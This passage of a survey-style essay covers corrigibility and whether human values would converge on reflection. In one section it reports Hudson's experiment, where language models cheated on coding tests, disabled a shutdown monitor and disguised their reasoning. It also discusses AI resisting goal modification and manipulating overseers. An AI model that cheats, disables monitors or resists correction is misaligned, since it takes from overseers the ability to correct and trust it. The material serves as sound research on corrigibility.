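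The limits are broader in a restaurant. A chef doesn't know what the next customer will order, so she avoids wasting ingredients that later dishes might need. She also puts the eggs where other chefs will look for them and clears counter space for everyone. These habits resemble much of what people want from a corrigible AI, including low impact and openness about what it is doing. Wentworth and Lorell propose building an AI in which *every* goal has these limits, with no final goal above them. If similar limits arise under many final goals, they could be a natural abstraction.

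Harms replied that the chefs accommodate one another because they all want the restaurant to succeed. He predicted that an AI with no final goal would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, and would have no reason to respect agents with other goals. One of the authors answered that the AI could build such things only if this didn't interfere with other subgoals, and would have to leave them available for others to use. Harms accepted that if one natural set of limits protects goals in general, building it into AIs might offer some hope.

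Another commenter suggested that an AI could coordinate its subgoals by inventing internal prices for space, energy and pollution. The AI would then take account of how pursuing one subgoal would hinder the others. But people would benefit from this market only if the AI gave them something to spend in it. Harms had already asked whether he could spend such an AI's money, and why. Wentworth and Lorell explain well why the parts of a plan would defer to one another, but not yet why the AI would count people's plans among its own. Agents with different ends usually need some other reason to cooperate.

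### Changing the goal so that it accepts updates

Rubi Hudson, a researcher at the University of Toronto, thinks that most of the properties usually listed under corrigibility aren't anti-natural. *Simplifying Corrigibility* (2024) reduces corrigibility to not resisting modification, and Hudson argues that designers can put the other properties into a system's ordinary goal. For example, it would be disastrous for a corrigible AI to build an incorrigible one, just as it would be for it to steer an asteroid into the Earth. Designers could try to prevent both by making the AI prefer outcomes that are easy to reverse. They can't prevent resistance to modification this way, because a system can usually do more to bring about whatever outcome it prefers if it keeps its goal.

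One commenter asked how anyone could tell from the state of the universe in 100 years whether an AI had manipulated him in 2032. Hudson replied that a preference for low-impact, reversible actions could prevent manipulation in the short term, although researchers don't yet know how to create such a preference. This doesn't answer the question, because manipulation is a way of bringing about an outcome, and a ranking of final outcomes can miss it.

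Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a way to remove the resistance. The designer first lets the system refuse any update at no cost, so it has no reason to spend effort on preventing updates in other ways. The designer then gives the system a new reward for each action:

new reward = Q(action, refusing updates) + δ if it accepts updates.

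Q is the total reward the system would expect under its original goal if it took a given action and refused all updates. If it accepts updates, it still gets Q, plus a small bonus, δ. It receives the reward as soon as it chooses an action, and it cares only about that immediate reward.

In Hudson's main example, an AI has to reach a target on a grid. The direct route crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables the tile. Suppose the target is worth 10 points, the tile triggers a request half the time, the detour to the button subtracts 1 point, and δ is 0.5.

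| Plan | Original goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.5 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.5 |

Under the original goal, the AI goes directly to the target and refuses to shut down, while under the new goal it takes the same route but accepts shutdown. Hudson proves that the method works for any goal that doesn't include preserving itself, and that it doesn't reduce performance until someone requests an update. No other corrigible goal performs better as measured by the original goal. The performance proofs assume that the world responds to what the AI does, not to which goal it has.

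Hudson's method did well in two grid experiments. In one, the AI had to accept shutdown requests from an authorized tile but disable an unauthorized tile. AIs trained with Hudson's method usually did this, while those trained in other ways almost never did.

Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. Hudson told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. In one version, Hudson told them to pass the tests and said they could disable the monitor. In another, the instructions described the transformed goal instead.

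| | Told to pass the tests | Given the transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to cheat | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The models with the transformed goal still cheated, as expected from a method designed to change only whether a system accepts correction. But Hudson only put the goal in the instructions and didn't train the models on it. The result may therefore reflect how well they follow instructions, and it is little evidence of whether a more capable system would acquire the disposition through training.

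Hudson's method supports the idea that corrigibility is simple in one respect. Given a goal G, the corrigible version takes only a few more lines to describe, so K(corrigible G | G) is small. But another of Hudson's theorems partly supports the claim that corrigibility is anti-natural. If a system has enough possible actions, a goal that lets people interrupt it partway through an action has to reward the choice of action and not its results. Systems with goals that reward results will therefore not have this kind of corrigibility, and designers would have to produce systems without such goals. Hudson thinks that pursuing only immediate reward is as reasonable a default for a neural network as pursuing long-term goals, but none of the experiments tested this.

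### Whether human values come back in

Nayebi (2026) describes corrigibility as a "universally neutral" target, because designers can aim for it without specifying everything that people value. That would be a great advantage, but several items on the usual list, such as low impact, seem to depend on human values. LessWrong's wiki article *Corrigibility* gives the example of an AI that cures cancer. People will then probably spend less on cancer research. This is a large side effect that nobody would mind, but an AI may be unable to tell it from a harmful one without knowing what people care about.

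The same problem affects the ban on manipulation. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, say that a corrigible agent follows its overseer's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them". Suppose a hospital's AI learns that its overseer is about to shut it down, and truthfully tells her that 30 patients will have to wait another day for their test results. This might be a helpful warning or an attempt to make her feel guilty. She could also complain if the AI said nothing. The AI can't tell whether it is manipulating her by checking whether its statement is true or affects her decision, because a good warning is also true and also affects decisions.

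"Manipulative" is therefore a thick concept, like "cruel". It may have a short description for a system that already understands people, and Christiano is probably right that such a system could recognize obvious cases. But a penalty for manipulation would give the system a reason to search for forms of influence that the definition misses. Soares and colleagues think designers should not build a system that would run this search, even if they expect the search to fail.

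The principal's wishes are also less definite than they look. In another of Harms's stories, Cora starts to distinguish Prince as a legal person from Prince as a set of memories and values, and can no longer say exactly whose wishes count. Cora tells Prince about the problem and offers to shut down, rather than choosing the interpretation it finds most natural. This is sensible, but it still requires Cora to decide whom to tell.

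Aliens might therefore share people's general idea of corrigibility but need different accounts of what it means to mislead an alien or follow its wishes. A system trained on human writing could learn the human accounts, perhaps with small errors. Harms hopes people could correct such errors with the system's help. Errors about manipulation are the hardest to correct this way, because a system could talk its overseers out of a correction without recognizing that it had manipulated them.

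## Whether reflection would bring values together

A system that persuades its overseers not to correct it may have given them a good argument or may have manipulated them. One way to tell is to ask whether they would still agree after learning more and thinking for longer. Philosophers have used a similar test to define what people really value, or what is really good. People's present values vary between cultures, but their values might agree after this kind of reflection, in which case these idealized values could still be a natural abstraction.

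### Ideal observers and extrapolated wishes

In 1952, the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that calling an act right means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. Firth's ideal observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine everyone's experiences, and is impartial, calm and consistent. Requiring the observer to judge correctly as well would make the definition circular. Because the definition says "any" ideal observer, an act doesn't count as right if two observers meet all the conditions but react to it differently. Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* cites Thomas Carson's view that if ideal observers agreed on only some issues, the truth would lie somewhere between objectivism and relativism.

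Firth remarked that any plausible description of such an observer would be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe objects that people have no clear way to find out how such a remote being would react, and no clear reason to care. He instead builds on Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an imagined bystander whom people construct by correcting their own ignorance and bias. Smith accepted that standards would still differ somewhat between countries. For example, spending that seemed stingy in a Polish nobleman might seem extravagant in a citizen of Amsterdam. Ben-Moshe thinks a spectator who considered everyone affected would still rule out slavery and genocide everywhere.

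Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied a similar idea to the question of what a superintelligent AI should do. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who wants to help Fred will see that, in a sense, he wants box B. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI extend this reasoning to all of humanity and work out what people would want if they

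- knew more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes;
- thought faster, and so noticed better ways to get what they want;
- were more like the people they wish they were, so that if Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but wishes he felt no hatred, the killing doesn't count;
- had grown up further together, instead of each reflecting alone.

The AI would act only where the resulting wishes cohere. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused wish held by 60%. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. Where the AI couldn't predict what people would decide, it would leave their options open. Yudkowsky treated some of these rules as provisional, but the proposal doesn't assume that people would agree about everything.

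### What naturalness would require

Suppose a woman begins with values s, meets arguments and experiences in order o, and reflects by procedure p, which determines such things as how far she trusts her intuitions over general principles. Call the values she ends up with R(s, o, p). Idealized values are a natural abstraction only if

distance between R(s, o, p) and R(s′, o′, p′) ≤ ε

for nearly all reasonable starting values, orders and procedures. The tolerance ε has to be small. If Yudkowsky is right about the fragility of value, two end points could look very similar and still recommend futures that are almost worthless by each other's standards.

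How much an AI would need to learn about people also depends on whose values would converge. If every capable reasoner would reach nearly the same values on reflection, idealized values would be like the sphere, and an AI could work them out without studying people. If only humans would converge, idealized values would be like the shape of the human body. An AI would need to learn about humans to know where to start, but it could study almost any group of them.

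Even if reflection would bring people's values together, those idealized values would be harder to learn than the concept of a tree. The data includes examples of trees, but nobody has finished reflecting, so a system would have to extrapolate the end point from how people reason now. It can do that only if their present reasoning already determines where they would end up.

### Facts that any reasoner could discover

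If moral realism is true, people who reflect well might discover the same moral facts, as mathematicians in different countries prove the same theorems. C. S. Lewis thought that cultures everywhere had recognized much of one objective morality. Carlsmith, discussing Lewis, describes such a morality as one that "all true-seeing minds would recognize". Carlsmith has argued against realism, and thinks its biggest problem is explaining how people could know moral facts. But he doesn't dismiss it, because similar puzzles arise about mathematics and consciousness.

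Realism doesn't guarantee convergence, since there could be moral facts that people are unable to discover. People might also agree on the facts without acting on them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay about whether humanity will achieve a very good future, suggests that the true morality might strike most people as alien. If moral beliefs always motivate action, people might prefer not to learn what it is; otherwise, they might learn it and carry on as before.

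The philosopher Derek Parfit, a realist, thought that moral theories were already closer together than they look. *On What Matters* (2011) examines three that philosophers usually treat as rivals. They tell people to follow, respectively,

- the principles that everyone could rationally want everyone to accept (Kantianism);
- the principles that nobody could reasonably reject (contractualism);
- the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them (rule consequentialism).

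Parfit argued that the only principles everyone could rationally choose are those that would make things go best, and that nobody could reasonably reject these. If he is right, the three theories all recommend the same principles once their faults are repaired. Parfit compared the theories' defenders to people climbing the same mountain from different sides. For example, all three would probably forbid the surgeon to kill a visitor for his organs, because people would fear hospitals if everyone accepted a principle that allowed it.

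Some Kantians and contractualists reject Parfit's versions of their theories, and his argument leaves out people who judge each act by its own results. Even if the argument fully succeeded, much of the dispute would remain, because people who agree to follow the principles that would make things go best can still disagree about what "best" means. For instance, one person might care only about happiness while another also cares about equality.

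### Progress or drift

Past moral change gives some reason to think reflection would bring values together. Over the past few centuries, many societies have abolished slavery, extended the vote and given women more equal rights. If better reasoning caused these changes, more reflection might continue them.

But people judge the past by present values, and past values changed into present ones, so history will look like progress even if the changes were random. Suppose a society's values move one step left or right along a line in each generation, with equal probability. After n generations, they will typically be about √n steps from where they started. Someone looking back would find that the values of 100 generations ago were about 10 steps from her own, those of 25 generations ago about 5 steps, and those of 4 generations ago about 2. She might easily conclude that her ancestors had gradually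 approached the truth.

Forethought offers several explanations of the spread of liberal values that don't involve better reasoning. The spread may have been an accident of history that would have gone differently if China had industrialized first or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. Liberal values may suit industrial economies, or countries may adopt them to make trade easier. Outside pressure also changes people's views. In 1890, when the US government was pressing the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the church's president announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

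Even real progress may have depended on the ability of oppressed groups to demand it. Forethought points out that many of them won better treatment by protesting and organizing, which the roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter each day can't do. It would be stronger evidence of convergence if societies with little contact had changed their minds for the same reasons, on questions where they had nothing to gain.

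### Choosing how to reflect

People who want to follow their idealized values still have to decide what counts as idealization. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would do the same to her has to decide whether her reflection should include reading it. She now sees the book as brainwashing, but would see it as insight after reading it.

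Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure and finds problems with all of them. The first is to ignore the woman's own attitudes and give her all the relevant information. But she could have all the information and still not know how to resolve conflicts between things she wants for their own sake, and she might reach different conclusions if she learned the same facts in a different order. The second is to use whatever procedure she favours now. But she may be torn about that too, and if her present preference settles the matter, she can't be mistaken about it, even if she prefers never to read anything that might change her mind. The third is to use the procedure she would favour after idealization. This is circular, and too many procedures would qualify, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips will be glad of the brainwashing.

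Yudkowsky recognized that it is circular to ask which definition of wisdom a person would choose if she were wiser. He suggested that she first ask which definition she would choose if she knew more and thought faster, and then use that definition to ask again. Her answers may eventually stop changing, though people who began differently could settle on different answers.

All reasonable procedures might still give nearly the same result. Carlsmith accepts that some conclusions look safe, since none of his plausible idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks. A realist can also compare procedures, at least in principle, by how well they find the truth. People who think that idealization *creates* the truth about what is valuable don't have that standard, so they need convergence more than realists do, and they also have less reason to expect it.

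### The same arguments in a different order

Suppose Nora is undecided about whether to care as much about strangers as about her own family. She keeps a score that starts at 0, with positive numbers favouring equal concern and negative numbers favouring her family. Two arguments impress her equally:

- a child's pain is just as bad if it happens far away (+3);
- a parent who cared no more for her own child than for any other wouldn't really love it (−3).

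If Nora adds the numbers, she ends at 0 in either order. But suppose she commits to a side once the score reaches 2 in its favour. After that, she gives opposing arguments only half their weight, because her commitment leads her to think of replies to them.

| Order | After one argument | After both | After two new arguments of the same strengths, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, then love | 3 | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 + 3 − 1.5 = 3 |
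| Love, then distance | −3 | −3 + 1.5 = −1.5 | −1.5 − 3 + 1.5 = −3 |

Nora weighs the same considerations in both cases, but she becomes committed to equal concern in one and to her family in the other. Further argument widens the difference between these commitments.

If Nora had heard every argument before committing herself, she would be at 0 and have no answer. Averaging the results of the two orders also gives 0. It also isn't clearly a mistake to give opposing arguments less weight. Someone who has accepted that love is partial can reasonably say that the argument about distance shows only that strangers matter, not how much.

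Philosophers seem susceptible to this kind of effect. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers a series of moral dilemmas. The order of the dilemmas affected both their verdicts and the general principles they endorsed afterwards. In a later study, making participants wait and encouraging them to consider other versions of the case did not reduce such effects.

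### Different starting points

Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. For example, people commonly think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and ancestors who felt the opposite would have left fewer descendants. Realists have to explain how this influence is related to the moral facts. If the two are unrelated, it would be a remarkable coincidence for people's values to be even roughly correct. Realists could instead say that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive the facts. Street thinks this is bad science, because attitudes like this partiality towards one's children would have helped ancestors reproduce whether or not they were true.

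Street concludes that truths about value depend on people's attitudes. On one such view, a person has a reason to do something if they would judge so in reflective equilibrium, which they reach by testing their judgements against one another until they fit together. Dale and Saad (2024) explain in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* that, if so, different courses of evolution would lead to different moral facts, much as different attitudes would lead to different rules of etiquette. Darwin imagined that if people grew up like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Reflection might make such creatures more consistent without ever leading them to stop killing their brothers.

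In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) defends realism by considering two cases. If pleasure is usually good, then evolution gave people many true beliefs by leading them to value pleasure. If it isn't, people are badly mistaken about value, and a realist can accept that. Other critics say that Street's reasoning would also undermine beliefs that have nothing to do with value.

Evolutionary arguments might even bring people's values closer together, if people gave up the values that those arguments discredited. Dale and Saad cite Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who argue that evolution discredits egoistic values but not impartial concern for everyone. But a mother who learns why natural selection favoured love for one's children won't usually decide to love hers less. A procedure for reflection would also have to settle whether an evolutionary explanation discredits a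 value.

Street's argument threatens convergence among all minds more than convergence among humans, because humans share most of their evolutionary history with each other but not with AI systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis (2012) holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant system that wanted only paperclips could learn all of ethics, including where human reflection leads, and keep its goal. Some realists reject the thesis because they think nobody could fully grasp a moral truth without being moved by it. The thesis is only about which minds are possible, so it doesn't show that humans would disagree after reflection.

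### What deliberation experiments can show

Researchers can't observe ideal reflection, but they can measure how discussion changes ordinary people's views. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie describe an experiment with 63 people in Colorado. Groups from Boulder, a mainly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mainly conservative one, separately discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Agreement grew within the groups, but the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, so the two cities' views moved further apart.

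Mixed groups with balanced information do somewhat better. Christian List and colleagues (2013) analysed deliberative polls, in which a varied sample of citizens reads briefing materials, questions experts and talks in small groups. Afterwards, participants were more likely to rank the options along a shared scale, such as from least to most public spending, but they didn't generally agree more about which option was best. In Wentworth's terms, discussion seems to have helped them share the inputs to their values without making the values themselves more alike.

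These experiments provide very little evidence about reflection under ideal conditions. Participants talk for a few hours or days, mostly about policies, and may go along with the group to avoid conflict. Forethought compares reflection to a walk. Two people who leave the same spot are still close together after ten metres, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart. Agreement after a weekend is therefore weak evidence that people would agree in the end, and any remaining disagreement might disappear with more time.

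A more informative experiment would give people the same arguments in random orders and follow them for a year or more. If the differences between the groups kept shrinking, order would probably matter less under better conditions. AI advisers could let participants explore far more arguments, but the experiment would need several advisers with different training, because participants who all used the same one might converge on its opinions.

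### Several stable end points

Reflection might also lead to a small number of different sets of values. Yudkowsky allowed for this in 2004, when he wrote that different initial definitions of what people want might lead to different self-consistent results, each best by its own standard. He was content with that as long as people ended up somewhere good to live.

In that case, idealized values would not be a single natural abstraction, but the set of end points could still be one. Many kinds of observer could discover the same set, just as they could work out that a country's drivers should all keep left or all keep right. Specifying one of eight end points takes only three more bits than describing the whole set, but a designer would still have to choose those bits. If people resemble Nora, their idealized values may depend on which argument they happened to hear first.

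Designers could avoid choosing among the end points by relying on what they all have in common. This overlap, like the minimum shared by the different views of punishment, would work better as a limit on what an AI does than as its goal. That fits Yudkowsky's rule that preventing an action takes less agreement than taking it.

People who reached different end points could also compromise. Forethought imagines a future in which people with common-sense values shape the Milky Way, while total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, get all the other galaxies within reach. Both groups could then get nearly everything they want. But this works only if each group can tolerate what the other does with its share, and it would fail if one filled its galaxies with something the other considered torture.

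## Whether normative concepts hold far outside human experience

Anyone who planned to fill a galaxy with what they value would have to apply words such as "wellbeing", "person" and "consent" to things nobody has encountered. People learned these words from ordinary cases, and a concept can be clear in all of those cases but have no definite meaning beyond them. Such a concept can still be a natural abstraction, because the tests for a natural latent apply only to the range of cases an observer considers. A coin's bias is a natural latent for large batches of flips but not for three flips, and temperature similarly fails to be one for three molecules.

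### Criteria that separate at extremes

In baseball, the fastest pitches out of the hand aren't quite the fastest across the plate, although the two speeds are closely correlated. *Why the tails come apart* explains this with a scatter plot. Correlated data form an ellipse, and because an ellipse has no sharp corner, the point furthest to the right isn't also the highest.

Suppose life satisfaction and daily pleasure are both standard normal (an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1) and have a correlation of 0.9. Someone picks the most satisfying of a million possible lives. Its satisfaction will be about 4.9 and its expected pleasure about 4.4 (0.9 × 4.9). Choosing by pleasure would have given a pleasure of about 4.9, and only about half a dozen of the million lives contain more pleasure than the chosen one, so it would hardly matter which measure was the true one.

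The loss can be much larger if a measure's errors are heavy-tailed, which means that the chance of a large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models a measure U as the sum of true value V and an independent error X. If large errors become rare fast enough and V has no upper limit, the expected V grows without limit as U rises. But if X is heavy-tailed and V's tail is sufficiently lighter, the expected V at extremely high U falls back to that of an option picked at random.

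For example, let true value be standard normal, and let the error be at least 0.01 and exceed any larger amount x with probability 0.0001/x². Half of the errors are then below 0.015, so the measure looks almost perfect in everyday use. The result of choosing the highest-scoring option depends on the number of options.

| Options searched | Highest true value available | Typical largest error | Average true value of the option chosen |
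|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.12 | 2.5 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 12 | 0.3 |
| 1 trillion | 7.1 | 12,000 | about 0 |

Among a trillion options, the size of the error almost always determines which one scores highest. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that if true value had the heavier tail instead, an extensive search would mostly find options with high true value.

An imperfect correlation is therefore not enough to show that moral concepts break down at extremes. The argument works only if errors can be far larger than the differences in true value, or if they depend on the kind of option being judged. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores from two reward models, which rate a language model's answers, and found that the scores mostly looked normally distributed. But they doubt that real errors are independent of true value. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*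 gave smiles as an example of a measure with dependent errors. Smiles are good evidence of happiness until someone fills the world with lifeless smiling figures. Choosing by such a measure can be worse on average than choosing at random, which is never true when errors are independent.

Moral theories seem to separate in this more drastic way. Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander's comparison of them to train lines that share a track through several stations and then end on opposite sides of the map. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups would agree about most of what a hospital should do, but with unlimited power, the first would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. A classical utilitarian would consider the empty universe far worse than the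 blissful one.

Carlsmith notes that people who use this argument still have to explain when and why the correlation breaks down. If it does, the argument implies that humans may disagree with each other as well as with AI systems. For example, some of Carlsmith's friends would accept a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or of pleasant experiences with no connection to reality, both of which Yudkowsky considers worthless.

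### Values whose objects disappear

A value can also lose its meaning when someone learns more about the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, and can no longer tell which states of the world meet its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis because the agent's ontology (the set of things in its model of the world) has changed.

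De Blanc's remedy is to translate between the old model and the new one. In a simple example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five. De Blanc used a program to find the translation that best preserved each model's predictions about what the agent would see and where its moves would take it. The best translation matched the ends of the two corridors and divided the new middle square almost equally between the two old inner squares.

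So the agent should still go to the right-hand end. But if it had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the same translation would give the second square a value of 1 and the middle square 0.503. The ends are easier to translate because the agent can see when it has reached one. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

Wei Dai's *Ontological crisis in humans* applies the idea of an ontological crisis to people. In its example, a robot that collects spare change has a model of the world made up of everyday objects. A prankster replaces this with a model based on particle physics, and the robot crashes because its goal refers to coins and the new model contains none. People similarly divide the world into themselves, other people and objects, but a list of particles doesn't identify any of these or show who is in pain.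 People avoid this problem by keeping their everyday model and using physics only to improve some of its predictions. Dai doubts that this would still work if many people had copies of themselves or merged into group minds.

One commenter replied that learning that apples are made of atoms had never made it hard to eat them. Another explained that this is because a person's brain turns the physical world into an everyday model and then judges what is in the model. Together, these steps assign values to physical states, even though the person has never thought in physical terms. This is a good answer wherever the first step gives a definite result, but a brain that has only ever dealt with separate people may have no definite way to count three copies of the same person.

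### Features that always went together

Armstrong calls it *model splintering* when the features behind a goal stop occurring together, and *concept extrapolation* when the goal is extended to the new situation. In an example from AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an AI learns from pictures of smiling people with "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with "sad". It then sees a picture of a smiling person with "sad" written on it. It can't tell from the earlier pictures whether the face or the word mattered.

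Such ambiguities are hard to list in advance. In another of Armstrong's examples, an AI learns to sort pictures that show either two zeros, one above the other, or two ones arranged the same way. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but the AI could use any single stroke of either. People can tell which features need to be distinguished only when some appear without the others in new data.

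Armstrong's *“Generalised” models* gives a political example of this, a Croatian who was both a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. While Croatia belonged to a communist Yugoslavia, he could be loyal to Croatia, Yugoslavia and communism at once. After Croatia declared independence in 1991, he had to choose. Someone who had studied him for years and predicted his behaviour perfectly until then might still not have known which loyalty was strongest.

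### People who can be copied

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known cases of this kind in ethics. In one, surgeons transplant the two halves of a man's brain into two new bodies, and both patients wake up with his memories and character. They can't both be him, because they are two different people, and neither has a better claim to be him than the other. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is continuity of memory and character, not identity, and the man has that continuity with both patients. Someone who thinks survival requires the same living body could accept all the facts of the case and reject this conclusion.

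In ordinary life, each body has one mind and one set of memories, so nobody has had to decide which of these a vote belongs to. A commenter on *Ontological crisis in humans* asked how to give everyone's views equal weight once minds can run on computers. Suppose 60 people in a town of 100 support a new road, 40 oppose it, and one opponent makes 30 copies of herself. If every mind has a vote, the road loses by 70 to 60. If the copies share their original's vote, it wins by 60 to 40, but a copy who has lived apart for twenty years and now supports the road has no vote of her own. The town could make new copies wait ten years before voting, but an opponent who planned ahead could still make copies ten years before a vote.

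Consent has a similar problem. Suppose a woman agrees to send a copy of herself on a dangerous mission, knowing that she won't have to go. The copy wakes up, remembers agreeing, and wants to stay at home. Normally the same person agrees, remembers agreeing and bears the risk, so people never had to say which of these consent depends on.

AI systems may raise questions about what a self is sooner than people do, since one model can run as many instances at once. Kulveit (2025) argues in *Do not tile the lightcone with your confused ontology* that an AI doesn't need to think of itself as a single instance, but may come to do so because people are shaping AI to resemble themselves. If that happened, agreement between people and AIs about what a self is would be poor evidence that the concept is natural.

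### Adding people

Parfit also described what he called the repugnant conclusion. Suppose one population has 10 billion people whose lives are worth 80 points each, and another has 10 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 0.1 points each. The totals are 800 billion and 1 trillion, so anyone who ranks populations by total wellbeing has to prefer the second.

Ranking outcomes by average wellbeing avoids this conclusion. If the number of people is fixed, the total and the average always rank outcomes in the same order, because the total is the average multiplied by that number. The two rankings can differ when the number changes. This is the underlying problem, and it doesn't require the trillions of people that make the conclusion striking. If a couple has a child whose life is good but below average, the total rises and the average falls.

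The average has its own problem. Suppose 100 people have 80 points each, and the choice is between adding

- one person with a miserable life at −10, for an average of 7,990/101 ≈ 79.1;
- ten people with worthwhile lives at 20, for an average of 8,200/110 ≈ 74.5.

Judged by average wellbeing, adding the miserable person is the better choice, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. In 2000, Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no ranking of populations by their members' wellbeing can meet all of a short list of conditions that most people find plausible.

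Philosophers and economists are still trying to solve this problem. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) proposes a solution that keeps the standard axioms of population economics. *Eigenism* (2026) measures how much people's lives overlap and counts the overlap only once. If M newcomers share little with an existing population of N people beyond biology, language and general culture, they add value in proportion to M/(N + M). For N = 10 billion, this fraction is 0.999 with 10 trillion newcomers and 0.999999 with a thousand times as many. It always stays below 1, so the newcomers' numbers alone can never outweigh everything else.

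This avoids the repugnant conclusion, but it makes the value of a stranger's life depend on how much it resembles other lives, which many people would find just as hard to accept. In 2021, however, a group of philosophers and economists argued that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion.

### How physical concepts fail

Scientific concepts also fail outside the cases in which people first used them. Armstrong told AXRP that the everyday idea of temperature has two modern descendants. One is the physicist's quantity, the rate at which a system's energy changes with its entropy, and the other is how warm something feels. When someone touches a metal spoon and a wooden one in the same cool room, the metal feels colder, but a thermometer gives the same reading for both. Nobody argues about which descendant is the true one, because a physicist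 and a glove designer can each use the one they need. Some old concepts, such as the ancient Greek element of fire, have no descendant, though predictions from the theory of elements, such as that a stone will sink in a pond, are still correct.

"Species" has a less tidy history. Biologists often define a species as a group whose members can breed with one another, but this doesn't work for bacteria, which reproduce by dividing. Biologists compare their genes instead, and where they draw the line between species is partly a matter of convention. So nonmoral concepts can also have several possible successors.

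One difference is that scientists can often test the successors. The ideal gas law and the more complicated van der Waals equation agree closely for thin gases. Their predictions differ for dense gases, and measuring the pressure shows which is closer. Total and average wellbeing rank outcomes the same way when the number of people is fixed, but no measurement shows which to use when it varies. Scientists can also use two successors for different purposes, whereas the town has to either build the road or not.

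Moral concepts sometimes extend well to new cases. Armstrong thinks the claim that all men are created equal extends fairly directly to votes for women, though many who first made the claim would have rejected that result. He thinks equal rights have been easy to extend partly because it is usually clear who is human, and that the idea would have been harder to apply if large numbers of Neanderthals had survived, with somewhat different abilities and values.

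### Recent tests with language models

If moral concepts are clear in familiar cases and indefinite elsewhere, judgements should vary more as cases become stranger. Studies of language models provide some indirect evidence. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that four now-old models matched people's judgements on 30 moral scenarios that may have been in the models' training data, but did worse when researchers changed the wording. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, but the models mostly rated the two campaigns alike. Since people have no difficulty with the altered case, this result shows a weakness in the models rather than in the concept.

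*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) is more relevant. It tested four models, and any two of them gave the same verdict in 63% to 77% of scenarios. When asked about the same scenario repeatedly, individual models gave identical verdicts in 87% to 96% of scenarios. When changing a scenario altered a model's verdict, the model had usually already wavered on that scenario. We would expect this of a concept with clear central cases and indefinite boundaries, although an ambiguous scenario is not necessarily an unfamiliar one.

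Models can also learn to extend a particular moral theory. *MoralReason* (2025) trained models to reason about ambiguous dilemmas in utilitarian or deontological terms. On dilemmas outside the training data, scores for following the theory rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules. Each theory therefore has enough structure for a learner to apply it to new cases, but this doesn't help anyone choose between the theories where they conflict.

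*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) tested models on questions that included unfamiliar kinds of beings and the welfare of AI systems. In English, the models' scores depended on whether their later training had used coding tasks or general helpfulness examples. Training unrelated to new kinds of minds can therefore affect how a model reasons about them.

None of these studies compares how much the same people disagree about familiar and unfamiliar versions of one question. Researchers could ask whether a woman must repay a loan that her twin took out, and whether she must repay one taken out by the person she was copied from. They would first need to check that everyone understood the facts. If people agreed about the twin but still disagreed about the copy after discussing it, the concept of debt would probably have no settled meaning for copied people.

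### Extending concepts, avoiding extremes or deciding

Armstrong thinks AI systems can extend human concepts safely. When a system detects that features which used to occur together no longer do, it should list several possible extensions of its goal, then ask people which they prefer or look for a plan that does reasonably well on all of them. One simple way to find such a plan is to add up the logarithms of each plan's scores and pick the plan with the highest total. A plan that scores 100 on one extension and 1 on another gets ln 100 + ln 1 ≈ 4.6, while a plan that scores 40 on both gets 2 × ln 40 ≈ 7.4, so the system chooses the second.

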